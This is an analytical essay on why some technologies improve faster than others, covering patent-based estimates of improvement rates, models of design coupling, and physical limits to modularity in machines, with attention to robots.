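The researchers first sorted 5.1 million US patents, granted between 1976 and mid-2015, into domains. At that time the patent office filed each patent under both an American and an international classification, and the researchers treated each overlap between an American class and an international one as a possible domain. For example, 62,113 patents were in the American class for combustion engines, 35,318 were in an international class for them, and 20,575 were in both. Only two patents were in both the class for image projectors and the class for electrical switchboards,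 fewer than the roughly nine expected by chance, so the researchers discarded that pair. After assigning each patent to one domain and dropping domains with fewer than 100 patents, they had 1,757 domains that contained 97% of the patents.

Next they calculated how central each patent was in the citation network. A patent is central if it often lies on the chains of citations that connect other patents, as an invention would if it built on many earlier ones and many later ones built on it. Because citation habits vary between fields and decades, the researchers compared each patent's score with its scores in 1,000 versions of the network in which they shuffled the citations at random but kept the number and age of each patent's citations the same. They then ranked each patent from 0 to 1 against others granted in the same year.

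The last step was to connect centrality with improvement. Across the 30 measured technologies, a domain's average centrality has a correlation of about 0.8 with the logarithm of its improvement rate. (An earlier predictor by Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, which combined the importance of patents with their immediacy, had a correlation of 0.76 with the rate.) With X for average centrality, the fitted equation is:

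k = e^(6.217X − 4.974)

Before correcting for the logarithmic fit, the estimated improvement rate is about 15% a year for a domain with an average centrality of 0.5 and about 29% for one with 0.6. Each extra tenth of centrality nearly doubles the estimate.

Singh and colleagues found that 82.7% of 1,757 technology domains improve by less than 25% a year, and more than 60% improve by less than 12.5%. Only 201, or about one in nine, exceed 36.5%, the rate they give for chips. A small number of very fast domains raise the average to 19%.

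All 20 of the fastest domains involve software. Software for controlling combustion engines, for example, improves by an estimated 176% a year, while the estimate for the engines themselves is 14%. A similar gap between a robot's control software and its body would not be surprising. However, the highest estimates deserve little trust. No measured technology in the calibration set improved by more than 65% a year, so anything above that is an extrapolation. For electronic computation, the predicted rate was 102% and the observed rate was 33%. The top estimate, 229% a year for network management, would mean a more than eight-billion-fold improvement in a decade, which seems implausible for client-server software.

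Slower technologies have a smaller error, but it is also usually on the high side. Triulzi and Magee give predicted and observed rates for the 30 measured domains, using a closely related measure of centrality. I.e., the equation is here predicting the very technologies that it was fitted to, which should flatter it. Even so, it misses by more than a factor of two in nine cases. It also overestimates ten of the eleven technologies that improve by less than 10% a year, including motors, engines and batteries. The estimates that Singh and colleagues give for hardware of this kind are higher than the measured rates too:

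| Technology | Measured rate | Gain in ten years | Rate estimated from patents | Gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 36.3% | 38 times | 42.6% | 71 times |
| Combustion engines | 5.7% | 1.8 times | 14.0% | 4.1 times |
| Batteries | 7.0% | 2.0 times | 13.3% | 3.8 times |
| Electric motors | 3.1% | 1.4 times | 8.8% | 2.4 times |

The domains do not match exactly, since the patent estimate for batteries includes fuel cells and the one for chips covers all semiconductor devices, but the gap between technologies is much the same either way. Over ten years, chips gain about 19 times as much as batteries and nearly 30 times as much as motors.

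### The slowest technologies are simple ones

The 20 slowest-improving domains in the survey by Singh and colleagues are nearly all simple mechanisms, which suggests that combining many engineering fields is not the main thing that slows progress. They include candles (2.8% a year), handles, towing hitches and clothes hangers (2.9% each) and hammocks (3.4%). Handles need very little integration, yet their estimated rate of improvement is about a fifth of the rate for combustion engines.

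This result comes partly from the method itself. A patent for a better coat hanger rarely lies on a chain of citations between other inventions, so the equation gives it a low rate whether or not hangers are improving. The measured series are better evidence, and they support the same conclusion. A permanent magnet is a single piece of material, and magnets improved by 4.8% a year. An MRI scanner combines a powerful magnet, radio equipment, electronics and software, and MRI scanners improved by 47.5% a year. CT scanners, which rotate an X-ray source around the patient, improved about as fast as processors. Both scanners produce images, so they gained directly from faster computing, and neither has to handle objects as a robot does. Still, both are complex machines that combine several fields, and both improved quickly.

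Singh and colleagues suggest that fast improvement needs particular conditions, while a technology can be slow for many reasons. One condition is borrowing from other fields. Better chips and algorithms can improve a scanner, for example, but do little for a hanger. Another condition is low coupling, which means that a technology's parts depend little on each other. Software designers achieve this by dividing programs into modules. Low coupling may be necessary for fast progress, but it can't be sufficient, because hammocks have almost no coupling and still improve slowly.

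The number of patents in a domain, a rough measure of research effort, accounts for only about 2% of the variation in estimated improvement rates between domains. This is compatible with the finding of Bloom and colleagues that chipmakers needed ever more researchers to keep up their pace, because they followed a single technology over time rather than comparing different ones. The 2% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the centrality scores had already been adjusted for differences between patent classes, including their size.

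The survey includes little about robots themselves. Robotics is not among the 50 largest domains. One patent category with many slow domains covers both hand tools and manipulators, but the slow domains Singh and colleagues name from it are handles, nail guns and similar tools, not robot arms.

### Why Smil's figures are lower

The energy scholar Vaclav Smil gives much lower rates. In IEEE Spectrum's *Moore’s Curse*, he argues that progress in electronics has raised false hopes for everything else, and that most gains in energy, materials and transport run at 1.5% to 3% a year. His examples include:

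- average American corn yields, up 2% a year since 1950
- the efficiency of steam turbines in power stations, up about 1.5% a year during the twentieth century
- the light that indoor lamps give per watt, up 2.6% a year from 1881 to 2014
- the fuel efficiency of new American cars, up 2.5% a year from 1973 to 2014
- the energy needed to make a tonne of steel, down about 1.7% a year from 1950 to 2010

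These figures don't contradict Magee's. For corn, both measure yield per acre and they agree closely, with Barry and colleagues finding rates of 1.2% to 2.4% a year. In other cases, the two sets of figures measure different things.

Most of the measures Smil chose are efficiencies, and physics limits how far an efficiency can rise. A turbine that turns 40% of its heat into electricity can never improve by more than a factor of 2.5. Farmer and Lafond make a similar point about coal power stations, which are about one-third efficient. Even raising that to two-thirds would only double their output per tonne of coal, and solar modules improve that much in about seven and a half years.

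Magee's measures often have no such ceiling, and several of them multiply different gains together. The measure for 3D printers multiplies speed by build volume and divides by layer thickness, machine size and cost. If each of these five quantities improved by 7.5% a year, the combined measure would improve by 37.5%, almost exactly the observed rate. The measure for LEDs is light per lamp, so it rises whenever manufacturers make a bigger lamp, even if the lamp is no more efficient. Neither kind of measure is wrong, but a difference between a combined measure for one machine and a single efficiency for another doesn't show that one machine's engineers did better.

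A robot buyer would care about both kinds of measure. A mobile robot's running time depends on the energy its battery stores per kilogram, which has no obvious ceiling in the historical data, and on its motors' efficiency, which can't exceed 100%. A combined measure such as tasks per hour per dollar could grow faster than any of its components, provided they improve together.

### From components to a whole machine

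The improvement rates for technology domains such as batteries and motors don't include the work of redesigning a machine to use the better parts. Suppose a robot carries 10 kilograms of batteries and 10 kilograms of motors. At the measured rates, after ten years the same weight of batteries could store twice the energy, and the same weight of motors could deliver 1.4 times the power. The robot's makers would still have to redesign its joints, frame and cooling to use the extra power.

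The data are also old. The series for batteries ends in 2004, before mass-market electric cars, and the one for motors ends in 1993. Both measure performance per kilogram, so they leave out any fall in price. The patent estimates stop in mid-2015, and MIT News describes them as predictions. Newer patents alone can't extend them, because the method needs two patent classifications and the American one has not been updated since May 2015. Anyone who applies these rates to robots today assumes that the rates have stayed constant, which most of the long series support, and that cheaper computing and machine learning have not yet made motors or batteries improve faster.

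## Why would dependence between parts slow a whole system down?

If changing one part of a machine forces changes in others, an improvement has to work for all of them together, which is less likely the more parts are affected. In a simple mathematical model of this idea, this coupling greatly slows a design's long-run progress, but the number of parts alone does not. There is some evidence, though not strong, that real technologies behave this way.

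### A model of trial and error

*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) tries to explain why costs so often follow Wright's law, and why they fall faster for some technologies than for others. It models a product as n components whose costs add up to the cost of the whole. A component can be a physical part or a step in a production process, such as moving a box across a room. A factory might use a forklift for that step at first and a conveyor belt later.

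A design structure matrix records which components depend on which. It is a square table, with a row and a column for every component, that systems engineers use to plan complicated projects. A mark in row i and column j means that a change to component j affects component i. The diagonal is always full, because every component affects itself. One matrix in the paper describes a car's brake system, which has 13 components. The number of marks in column j is d, the number of components that a change to component j affects.

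Innovation then consists of many attempts, each with four steps:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Use the matrix to find every component that a change to it affects, including itself. These form its cluster.
3. Draw a new random cost for each component in the cluster.
4. If the new costs add up to less than the old ones, keep them all. Otherwise, keep all the old ones.

Coupling slows progress at the last step. A cheaper motor doesn't help if it needs a new battery that costs more than the motor saves.

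### Why success gets rarer

Suppose each attempt to improve a single component draws a new cost at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If the component costs 0.1 now, an attempt has a one in ten chance of finding a lower cost. A successful attempt halves the cost on average, which also halves the chance of the next success. Improvements therefore stay about the same size in percentage terms, but each takes about twice as long to find as the last. After t attempts the average cost is 1/(1 + t), so ten times as many attempts bring the cost down to about a tenth.

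In a cluster of d components, each attempt draws d random numbers, which together pick a random point in a d-dimensional cube. The attempts that lower the total are the points in one corner of the cube, where the coordinates add up to less than the current total, C. With two components the cube is a square and the corner is a triangle of area C²/2. In general, as long as C is no more than 1, the chance of success is:

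p = C^d / d!

where d! is 1 × 2 × … × d. The corner takes up a smaller and smaller share of the cube as d rises:

| Components in the cluster | Chance of success when each costs 0.1 | Chance of success when each costs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 222 | 1 in 222,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 940 | 1 in 9.4 million |

When costs fall tenfold, an attempt to improve a lone component becomes 10 times less likely to succeed, and an attempt to improve a cluster of four becomes 10,000 times less likely. Coupling has little effect early on, though. When every component still costs 0.5, half of all attempts succeed whatever the size of the cluster, because a random total is as likely to fall below the middle of the range as above it. A tightly coupled machine can therefore improve quickly while its design is still poor and slow down later, so its early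 progress doesn't reliably predict its long-run rate.

### The long-run rate

The average gain per attempt is the chance of success times the size of a typical success. With all costs equally likely, the chance is proportional to the cost raised to the power d, and the size is proportional to the cost itself. Solving the resulting equation gives the model's main result:

cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd*))

- t is the number of attempts so far, including the failures.
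- γ (gamma) is the difficulty of finding a cheaper version of a single component. The chance of drawing a cost below c is proportional to c^γ. If γ is 1, one draw in ten falls in the cheapest tenth of the range, and if γ is 2, only one in a hundred does.
- d* is the design complexity, the degree of coupling that limits how fast the slowest part of the design improves. If every component affects the same number of components, d* is simply that number, d.

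This is Wright's law with attempts in place of cumulative production. If the two are proportional, γd* = 3 gives a progress ratio of about 80%, which is a typical value in real data. With γ = 1, the model gives these results for different degrees of coupling:

| d* | Increase in attempts that cuts cost tenfold | Share of cost left when attempts double |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 50% |
| 2 | 100 times | 71% |
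| 3 | 1,000 times | 79% |
| 4 | 10,000 times | 84% |

Suppose engineers have made 1,000 attempts so far and continue to make 1,000 a year. Cutting the cost to a tenth of today's will take nine more years if d* = 1, and about 10,000 years if d* = 4. The example is extreme because it keeps the number of attempts per year fixed, which is rare in a growing industry, but even a large increase in effort would not reduce 10,000 years to nine.

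### Many parts, many fields

The number of components, n, delays cost reductions but does not appear in the exponent. Each attempt changes a smaller share of a larger product, so in the model a design with ten times as many parts needs about ten times as many attempts to reach the same fraction of its original cost. That multiple stays fixed, and after the initial delay each doubling of attempts lowers the cost of both designs by the same percentage. A larger product may also have more engineers working on it, which would shorten the delay.

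The model has no variable for engineering fields either. A machine could combine ten fields and still improve quickly if the specialists in each could change their own part without disturbing the others. A gearbox belongs almost entirely to mechanical engineering, but it could improve slowly because its gears have to mesh with each other and fit in one housing. So according to the model, the objection that combining many fields slows progress is right only if the extra fields add coupling between parts. Whether they do depends on the physics of the particular machine.

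### When one part holds back the rest

In most real designs, some components affect many others and some affect none. McNerney and colleagues found that the model's long-run rate then depends on:

d* = max over i of (min over j of d_j)

where i is any component, j is any component whose cluster includes i, and d_j is the size of that cluster. To apply the formula, an engineer first finds the smallest cluster that each component belongs to, and then takes the largest of these numbers. A made-up machine with four components shows how this works:

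| Component | Components that a change to it affects | Size of its cluster | Smallest cluster it belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover | cover | 1 | 1 |
| Battery | battery, frame | 2 | 2 |
| Frame | frame, battery, motor, cover | 4 | 2 |
| Motor | motor, battery, frame, cover | 4 | 4 |

A new frame affects all four components, but a new battery changes only the battery and the frame. The frame can therefore improve fairly quickly through battery changes. Every change that involves the motor affects all four components, so the motor is the bottleneck and d* is 4.

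The bottleneck limits how fast the whole system gets cheaper because the other parts' costs fall faster, so the bottleneck becomes a growing share of the total. Suppose the cover and the motor cost $50 each and γ is 1. Once the number of attempts has grown 10,000-fold, the cover costs half a cent and the motor costs $5, which is 99.9% of their combined cost. Further improvements to the cover can then save at most half a cent.

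Engineers can speed up improvement a lot by redesigning the right connection between parts. If they gave the motor a standard mounting, so that a new motor affected only itself and the battery, d* would fall from 4 to 2, and a tenfold cost cut would take 100 times as many attempts instead of 10,000 times as many. Making the frame independent of the battery would leave d* at 4, because the motor would still be just as hard to change.

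A bottleneck also makes progress uneven. McNerney and colleagues simulated three seven-component designs 50,000 times each. In one design, four components tied for slowest, each with a smallest cluster of two. Good luck with one component made up for bad luck with another, so the total cost fell steadily. In another design, the slowest component had a smallest cluster of four, and the next slowest had one of two. That design's total cost stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped sharply.

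The drops are large because of the geometry. If one component accounts for nearly all of the cost of a cluster of four, a successful attempt reduces that component's cost, on average, to a fifth of the cluster's old total. The other three usually become more expensive in the same attempt, but they also belong to smaller clusters, so engineers soon bring their costs down again. The lasting effect is that the bottleneck's cost falls by about 80%.

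Two manufacturers could thus start with the same design, work equally hard and make very different amounts of progress in twenty years. Several years without progress in a tightly coupled machine don't show that it has reached a limit, and one sudden improvement doesn't mean another will follow soon.

### Engineers do not search at random

Engineers know a good deal about which changes are worth trying, but the model draws every new cost at random. McNerney and colleagues accept that an intelligent designer should do better, and that the predictions might change if each attempt started from the current design. They also keep the matrix fixed, although engineers often improve a product by rearranging how its parts connect, as with the motor mounting above.

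d* is also hard to measure because its value depends on how finely an engineer divides the product. A matrix of whole subsystems, such as "fuel system" and "electrical system", will generally give a different value from a matrix of individual parts. There is also no good independent way to measure γ, so it can be hard to tell whether a technology improves slowly because it has high coupling or because its components are hard to improve. In 2011, when the final version of the paper came out, co-author Jessika Trancik told MIT News that the method was for now most useful for comparing technologies with similar components but different design complexity, such as rival types of solar cell. γ should be roughly the same for both technologies in such a comparison.

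In the same article, the economist Koen Frenken suggested testing the theory by giving people problems of varying complexity. Frey and Hirschi had already run a similar experiment, described in *The Effects of Coupling on Parameter Design* (2002). They asked twelve people to move sliders on a screen until a set of gauges all reached their target ranges. Each slider moved one gauge in the uncoupled tasks and every gauge in the coupled tasks. The participants could not use pen and paper or see the equations linking the sliders to the gauges. The gauges changed only when the participants pressed a button, much as an engineer learns the effect of a change only after running a test.

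With two sliders, coupling raised the average time only from 24 seconds to 40, but its effect was much larger with more sliders. The time for uncoupled tasks rose in proportion to the number of sliders, while the time for coupled tasks multiplied by about 3.4 with each slider added. At that rate, a coupled task with five sliders takes about 39 times as long as one with two. Frey and Hirschi tried six sliders in a pilot study, but many people became frustrated and gave up.

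Frey and Hirschi's explanation resembles the model. People facing three or more coupled sliders moved almost as if they were sampling points at random around the target, and a target of fixed width takes up a smaller share of the space with every dimension added. The work a computer needs to solve the same equations grows only with the cube of the number of variables. Frey and Hirschi therefore concluded that engineers need to avoid coupling because of the limits of human thought, not because of a general principle of design. But the comparison favors the computer, since it starts with the equations, while the engineers of a new machine often have to discover them by building and testing.

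These were games with sliders, and Frey and Hirschi urge great care in applying the results to real engineering. Another experiment suggests that how steeply the penalty rises depends on the task. When people assembled models of molecules, their effort rose only as the 1.48th power of a measure of structural complexity, so twice the complexity took about 2.8 times the effort. Grogan and de Weck (2016) cite this result in *Collaboration and complexity*, where they also report their own version of the slider experiment, in which people worked alone, in pairs or in threes. They too found that time grew geometrically with the size of coupled tasks.

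They also found that collaboration, which McNerney's model leaves out, took up about 50% to 60% of the time for pairs and 60% to 80% for groups of three. The experimenters had deliberately made communication hard by giving each person control of only some of the sliders and gauges and hiding the others' screens. The effect of team size did not depend on the number of variables, in coupled or uncoupled tasks. This gives the "many fields" objection some support that is separate from coupling between parts, because a machine that combines several fields needs several specialists, who spend time explaining things to each other. But if the slider tasks are any guide, this multiplies the effort by a factor that stays the same as the problem grows, whereas coupling makes the effort rise more and more steeply.

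### From attempts to yearly rates

If attempts grow exponentially, the model predicts that cost falls by a constant percentage each year, by the same reasoning as in Sahal's identity. Suppose the total number of attempts doubles every two years and γ is 1. The cost then halves every two years if d* is 1 and every eight years if d* is 4. In the model, then, coupling slows the improvement but leaves it exponential.

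In a 2016 doctoral thesis at MIT, Basnet, in *Modeling technical performance change using design fundamentals*, offered a reason why attempts might grow exponentially. Inventors create new ideas by combining existing ones, often from other fields. If each idea in a common pool gets one chance per year to combine with another, and a quarter of the pairs produce something new, then the pool grows by an eighth every year. The pool would stagnate once inventors had tried every combination, but science keeps adding basic ideas to it. Basnet and his supervisor Christopher Magee then added the coupling from McNerney's model and a second factor, scaling. With k for a technology's yearly improvement rate, their result is:

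k = (A / d) × g

Here g is the growth rate of the pool of ideas, which is the same for every technology. A is the scaling exponent, which measures how strongly performance responds to the size of the design. If performance is proportional to a dimension raised to the power A, a 1% change in that dimension changes performance by about A%. (For a technology that improves as it shrinks, A is the exponent without its minus sign.) Finally, d is the average number of components that a change to one component affects, counting the changed component. Doubling d halves the yearly rate.

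Chips have an unusually large A. Shrinking a transistor makes it faster as well as smaller, so computing per unit of volume rises with at least the inverse cube of the transistor's length. A larger combustion engine gives somewhat more power per litre, because its power grows with its volume and its heat losses with its surface, but its A is at most about 1. The measured rates of the two technologies differ by a factor of more than six. By this estimate, scaling explains a factor of three or four, which leaves a factor of about two for coupling or other causes. Shrinking may therefore have mattered more than low coupling in making chips exceptional, although two technologies are too few to be sure.

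Basnet and Magee thought d might reasonably range from 1 to about 6. With a threefold or fourfold range in A, improvement rates would then differ by a factor of 18 to 24, and the measured rates differ by a factor of 22. The agreement is encouraging but proves little, because they estimated the upper limit for d without measuring it.

Their d also differs from McNerney's d* because it is an average, which can hide a bottleneck in a robot's design. In the four-part machine above, the standard motor mounting lowers the average from 2.75 to 2.25, which would raise the yearly rate by about a fifth, but it halves d*, which would double the rate. An engineer who used the average would badly underestimate the value of the new mounting.

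### Counting words in patents

The obvious test of the theory is to collect design structure matrices for many technologies, calculate the coupling and compare it with the measured rates of improvement. Basnet and Magee looked for such matrices for their 2017 paper, *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, but found only one for a technology whose improvement rate they knew. Drawing one up for a jet engine or an MRI scanner takes long interviews with many engineers, and it may be impossible for a product designed thirty years ago.

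They used patents instead, on the theory that inventors who struggle with coupling will complain about it. Two researchers read 60 patents on batteries, capacitors, wind power, solar cells and CT scanners. They looked for passages about three kinds of interaction: conflicts between functions, effects of one component on another, and unwanted side effects such as corrosion or heat. From these passages they drew up a list of 30 words that might signal an interaction, and tried them out on another 430 patents. They dropped most of the words as too rare. They also dropped "problem", which signalled an interaction only 58% of the time, and "parasitic", which never appeared in 12 of the technologies. Six words survived, some of them as roots that also matched related forms:

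| Word | Share of uses that signalled an interaction |
|---|---|
| overcome | 98% |
| undesirable | 94% |
| prevent | 83% |
| disadvantage | 81% |
| requirement | 75% |
| failure | 72% |

Basnet and Magee then counted these words in the titles, abstracts, backgrounds and summaries of the 100 most-cited patents for each of 27 technologies, and divided by the total number of words. Aircraft had the highest share, followed by electric power transmission and flywheels. CT scanners had the lowest, and superconductors, MRI scanners and one type of 3D printing were only slightly higher.

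If coupling slows improvement as the formula implies, technologies with a low word count should improve quickly. Basnet and Magee found a correlation of 0.56 between the improvement rate and the inverse of the count. A correlation that strong would arise by chance about twice in a thousand tries if the two were unrelated (p = 0.002). Differences in word count account for about 31% of the variance in improvement rates (0.56 squared). The rest comes from errors in the data, causes outside the theory, or scaling, which they did not measure.

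With only 27 technologies, the size of the effect is quite uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.23 to 0.78, which means the correlation could account for about 5% to 60% of the variance. Basnet and Magee repeated the calculation for 20 random groups of 14 technologies and got correlations between 0.41 and 0.81, so one or two odd technologies are unlikely to have produced the result. But the groups come from the same 27 technologies and overlap heavily, so they are not 20 independent confirmations.

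The word count is less precise than the percentages make it look. The researchers checked what the words meant for only five technologies, and they left out a 28th, genome sequencing, because chemical formulas in its patents distorted the count. The count for MRI scanners is also oddly low for machines that combine several technical fields. Engineers may be able to improve a scanner's software and electronics without changing its magnet, in which case the coupling that matters really is low. Or inventors in that field may describe their difficulties in other words.

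A more serious worry is that the count may partly measure something else. Machines that carry a lot of power tend to leak, corrode and overheat, so their patents will mention failures and how to prevent them. Technologies that handle information also improve faster than those that handle energy or materials, as the measured rates showed. The correlation could therefore reflect the difference between these two groups, and coupling would be only one of several possible reasons for that difference. Electrical telecommunication doesn't fit this explanation, because it handles information but has one of the five highest counts. Testing whether the correlation holds among energy technologies alone would help, though dividing 27 cases into groups would leave very few in each.

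Cause and effect might also run the other way. In a field that improves slowly, inventors may spend their time correcting the faults of a familiar design, and so write more about disadvantages to overcome. The correlation also does not test whether the rate is proportional to 1/d, as the formula requires, since many other decreasing relationships would produce a similar correlation. The study makes it more likely that coupling slows improvement, but it is not enough to calculate how fast a robot will improve.

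### Other explanations for slow progress

Later research considers other factors besides coupling. *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (2020), a review of cost trends in clean energy, attributes the differences between technologies to design complexity and the need for customisation, which is the extent to which suppliers have to adapt each unit to its site or user. Design complexity, the central quantity in the theory, still had no standard measure nine years after the McNerney paper. The review notes that researchers measure it in several different ways and calls for systematic, replicable comparisons.

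Customisation could slow progress even in a machine with little coupling between its parts, because what engineers learn from one installation may not help with the next. Competing designs can have the same effect. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), on equipment that makes hydrogen by splitting water, describes technologies whose variants differ so much in materials and manufacture that experience with one helps little with another. Each variant then moves down its own cost curve. It is still unclear whether such fragmentation also changes the learning rate.

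McNerney's formula shows roughly how much fragmentation might raise costs. If ten manufacturers split a fixed number of attempts equally among ten incompatible designs, each design gets a tenth of them. With γ = 1 and d* = 1, each design then costs ten times as much as a shared one would, but if d* is 4, it costs only 1.8 times as much. Makers of loosely coupled machines therefore have more to gain from common standards, because each attempt lowers their costs more.

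*Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) raises a different objection to search models like McNerney's. These models account well for the power law, but they can't explain why people who try repeatedly at something often split into two groups with diverging results. In McNerney's model, everyone working on the same design improves at the same long-run rate, and only luck separates their results. If some robot makers learn from their failures and others do not, an industry average could be misleading about both groups.

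The simplest alternative to coupling as an explanation for slow progress is size. According to HIMS's *Think small learn fast might be the way to go* (2020), a news item from an institute at the University of Amsterdam, Bart Sweerts, Remko Detz and Bob van der Zwaan compared 41 energy technologies and found that costs fell faster for those with smaller units. A manufacturer can build more small units for the same money, which gives it more chances to try something new. Size and coupling are hard to separate in these data because a large power plant usually has more parts that depend on each other. For robots, the two explanations may lead to opposite forecasts. A robot is much smaller than a power station, so its cost should fall quickly based on size alone, but slowly if its parts are tightly coupled.

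## Can a machine be divided into independent parts as a chip is?

Engineers can divide a low-power machine into independent parts almost as freely as a chip, but they have much less freedom with one that has to drive, lift or fly. The mathematical theory of coupling does not explain where the links between parts come from. Daniel Whitney, an engineer at MIT, argues that in powerful machines they come from physics, so better design methods can't remove them. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, later tried to prove the opposite by designing a military vehicle the way engineers design chips. The attempt produced a lot of software but apparently no complete vehicle, so it did not settle the question.

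DARPA also helped prompt Whitney's argument. It had funded research by him and his colleagues on the assembly of complicated mechanical products. Their sponsors then urged them to "get smart" and copy the methods of chip design. They replied that machines were fundamentally different, but failed to convince the sponsors. Whitney published the argument in 1996 as "Why Mechanical Design Will Never be Like VLSI Design". (VLSI, or very-large-scale integration, means putting huge numbers of transistors on one chip.) His *Physical Limits to Modularity* (2005) gave a fuller version.

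### How chip designers work

A design is modular if engineers can change its parts separately, and integral if they have to change them together. Chip designers keep their designs modular by working in two stages. First, specialists design a small set of circuit elements, such as logic gates, work out how to manufacture them, and test them thoroughly. This stage can take hundreds of people and millions of dollars. The specialists store the elements in a library, with rules for combining them. Other designers then design a processor from these elements without redesigning any of them.

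Machine designers have no such library for most of the parts that do the main work. Whitney gives rough figures for products of the 1990s, from which the last column follows:

| Product | Parts | Designers | Years | Parts per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessor | 3 million | 300 | 3 | about 3,300 |
| Car | 10,000 | 750–1,500 | 4 | about 2–3 |
| Airliner | 3 million | 5,000 | 5 | about 120 |

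The last column exaggerates the advantage of chips, because most of a processor's transistors are copies of a few types, while a car's designers have to design thousands of different parts. But Whitney is trying to explain why chips and cars differ in this way. If copying proven elements saves so much work, car makers have a strong reason to do it too.

Modularity also saves a lot of testing. Suppose a product has five subsystems and engineers have four candidate versions of each. If every version behaves the same way whatever it is connected to, they can test the 20 versions separately and pick the best of each. If each version's behaviour depends on the other four subsystems, there are 4^5, or 1,024, complete products to compare. Engineers would not build them all, but Whitney points out that in an integral design, even swapping one module means building and testing a whole system again.

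### Isolation or power

Whitney's central argument concerns impedance, the amount of push needed for a given flow. In a circuit it is volts per amp, and in a machine it is force per unit of speed. On a bicycle, for example, an electronic sensor that counts the turns of the wheel takes almost no power from the rider, so its maker can redesign it without considering the rider. A loaded trailer, however, pulls back on the rider, an effect Whitney calls back-loading. The rider slows down and has to change gear, which matches the impedance of the legs to that of the load.

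A little arithmetic shows that isolating parts conflicts with passing power between them. Suppose a power source has internal impedance R and supplies a load whose impedance is r times as large. The load then receives 4r/(1 + r)² of the most power that the source could deliver to any load. This fraction is largest when r = 1, i.e., when the impedances match. The last column of the table gives the effect on the first load when someone connects a second one like it:

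| Load impedance ÷ source impedance (r) | Share of the available power that the load receives | Fall in voltage when a second load joins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 33% |
| 10 | 33% | 8% |
| 100 | 4% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0004% | 0.0001% |

Chip designers work near the bottom of the table. According to Whitney, they make the impedances differ by a factor of a million or more, so the behavior of one circuit element hardly depends on the next. Almost no power gets through, but they need only the information. If an element has to drive too many others, they can insert an amplifier. Engineers who wanted the same ratio between a turbine and a propeller would need a turbine "the size of a house" and a propeller the size of a small cooling fan. They match the two impedances instead, so they can't design the turbine and the propeller independently.

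Parts that draw high power can still be isolated from one another, but only if their power source is much larger than the load. Household lights barely dim when someone switches on a kettle, because power stations are enormous compared with a kettle. The kettle's maker therefore needs to know little more than the voltage. A source that large is practical for a factory robot plugged into the mains, but not for an aircraft or a walking robot, which has to carry its own.

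### Side effects and shared parts

Every machine has unwanted side effects, such as heat, vibration and wear, but chip designers can usually suppress the ones in chips. A five-volt circuit treats anything from 0 to 0.5 volts as a 0 and anything from 4.5 to 5 volts as a 1, so a small error disappears at the next element instead of growing. If two wires interfere, a designer can move them apart.

In a powerful machine, the most dangerous side effects can carry about as much power as the main function, and engineers have no equivalent way to cancel them. Side effects also spread by routes that drawings don't show. For example, vibration from a motor can loosen a bolt somewhere else. Whitney reports that machine designers often spend more time on side effects than on the main function. He thinks this explains why designers seem to need so much effort for a product with so few parts.

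Designers also deliberately accept another kind of coupling because weight and space are limited. The case of a car's automatic transmission holds the fluid, muffles noise, carries part of the driving load and keeps dozens of gears, shafts and clutches in position. Giving each job to a separate part would make the transmission bigger and heavier. But when one part does several jobs, a change that helps it do one can easily make it worse at another.

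Standard connections also add weight. The pins that connect a disk drive to a computer are much larger than the tiny currents require, so manufacturers can agree on one shape for all drives with almost no penalty. A connection that carries a large force needs its full size to bear the load, so engineers usually have to design it for the particular machine.

### A jet engine

In a jet engine, improving one part can force changes to several others. A compressor at the front squeezes air into a combustion chamber, and a turbine behind the chamber takes power from the hot gas to drive the compressor through a shaft. Suppose engineers design a better compressor that squeezes the air harder. It needs more power at a given shaft speed, so they have to redesign the turbine to supply it, and the shaft has to carry more torque. Engine makers also use some of the compressed air to cool the turbine blades,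 and because that air is now hotter, the blades are harder to protect.

The rotating parts also show how side effects grow with power. If a rotor turning 10,000 times a minute has ten grams too much on one side, 30 centimetres from its axis, the excess pulls outwards with a force of about 3,300 newtons, the weight of a third of a tonne. Doubling the speed quadruples the pull. Whitney writes that engineers must balance a jet engine's rotor to within about one part in ten thousand, or it will "simply explode". The digital circuit, by comparison, tolerates voltage errors of 10%.

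A jet engine is still partly modular to an aircraft maker. Boeing bought the engines for its 777 from subcontractors, who could do much of their work separately. The parts inside an engine depend most tightly on each other. The boundary between the engine and the wing is easier to define, though the engine's weight and vibration still affect the wing.

### Where machines can be modular

Whitney allows for exceptions, some of which matter for robots. Machine designers already choose fasteners, valves, pipe fittings and motors from catalogues. A robot maker who buys standard motors gets some of the benefit of a library of standard parts, but the motors don't quite fit the job. The Japanese car-parts manufacturer Denso made many different alternators and radiators by combining a limited set of similar parts on the assembly line. According to Whitney, the modular approach fails in systems with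 severe limits on weight, space or energy. A robot arm bolted to a factory floor has looser limits than a humanoid robot, so its designers should have more freedom to use standard modules.

Some engineers have automated parts of machine design in the way chip designers do. *The Performance of a Mechanical Design 'Compiler'* (Ward and Seering, 1989) describes a program that took a schematic and a specification and returned the catalogue numbers of the best parts. It worked on various mechanical and hydraulic power transmissions, which are the kind of power-carrying system that Whitney considers difficult. But it chose only among existing parts, and Ward (2001) admitted in *Mechanical Design Compilers* that it represented only the crudest geometry, such as the height of a shaft above a base plate. He added that hardly anyone had imitated it, although similar programs dominated the design of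 chips and software.

Erik Antonsson, a mechanical engineer at Caltech, had an exchange with Whitney that was published in *Correspondence* (Whitney and Antonsson 1997). Antonsson's research group later tried to bring ideas from chip design into mechanical engineering. Engineers designing a memory chip can specify what each region should do and let a computer lay it out using standard procedures. According to Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*, Antonsson's student Bingwen Wang was trying to do the same for electromechanical systems. The article described work in progress, so it is weak evidence that the approach succeeds with large machines.

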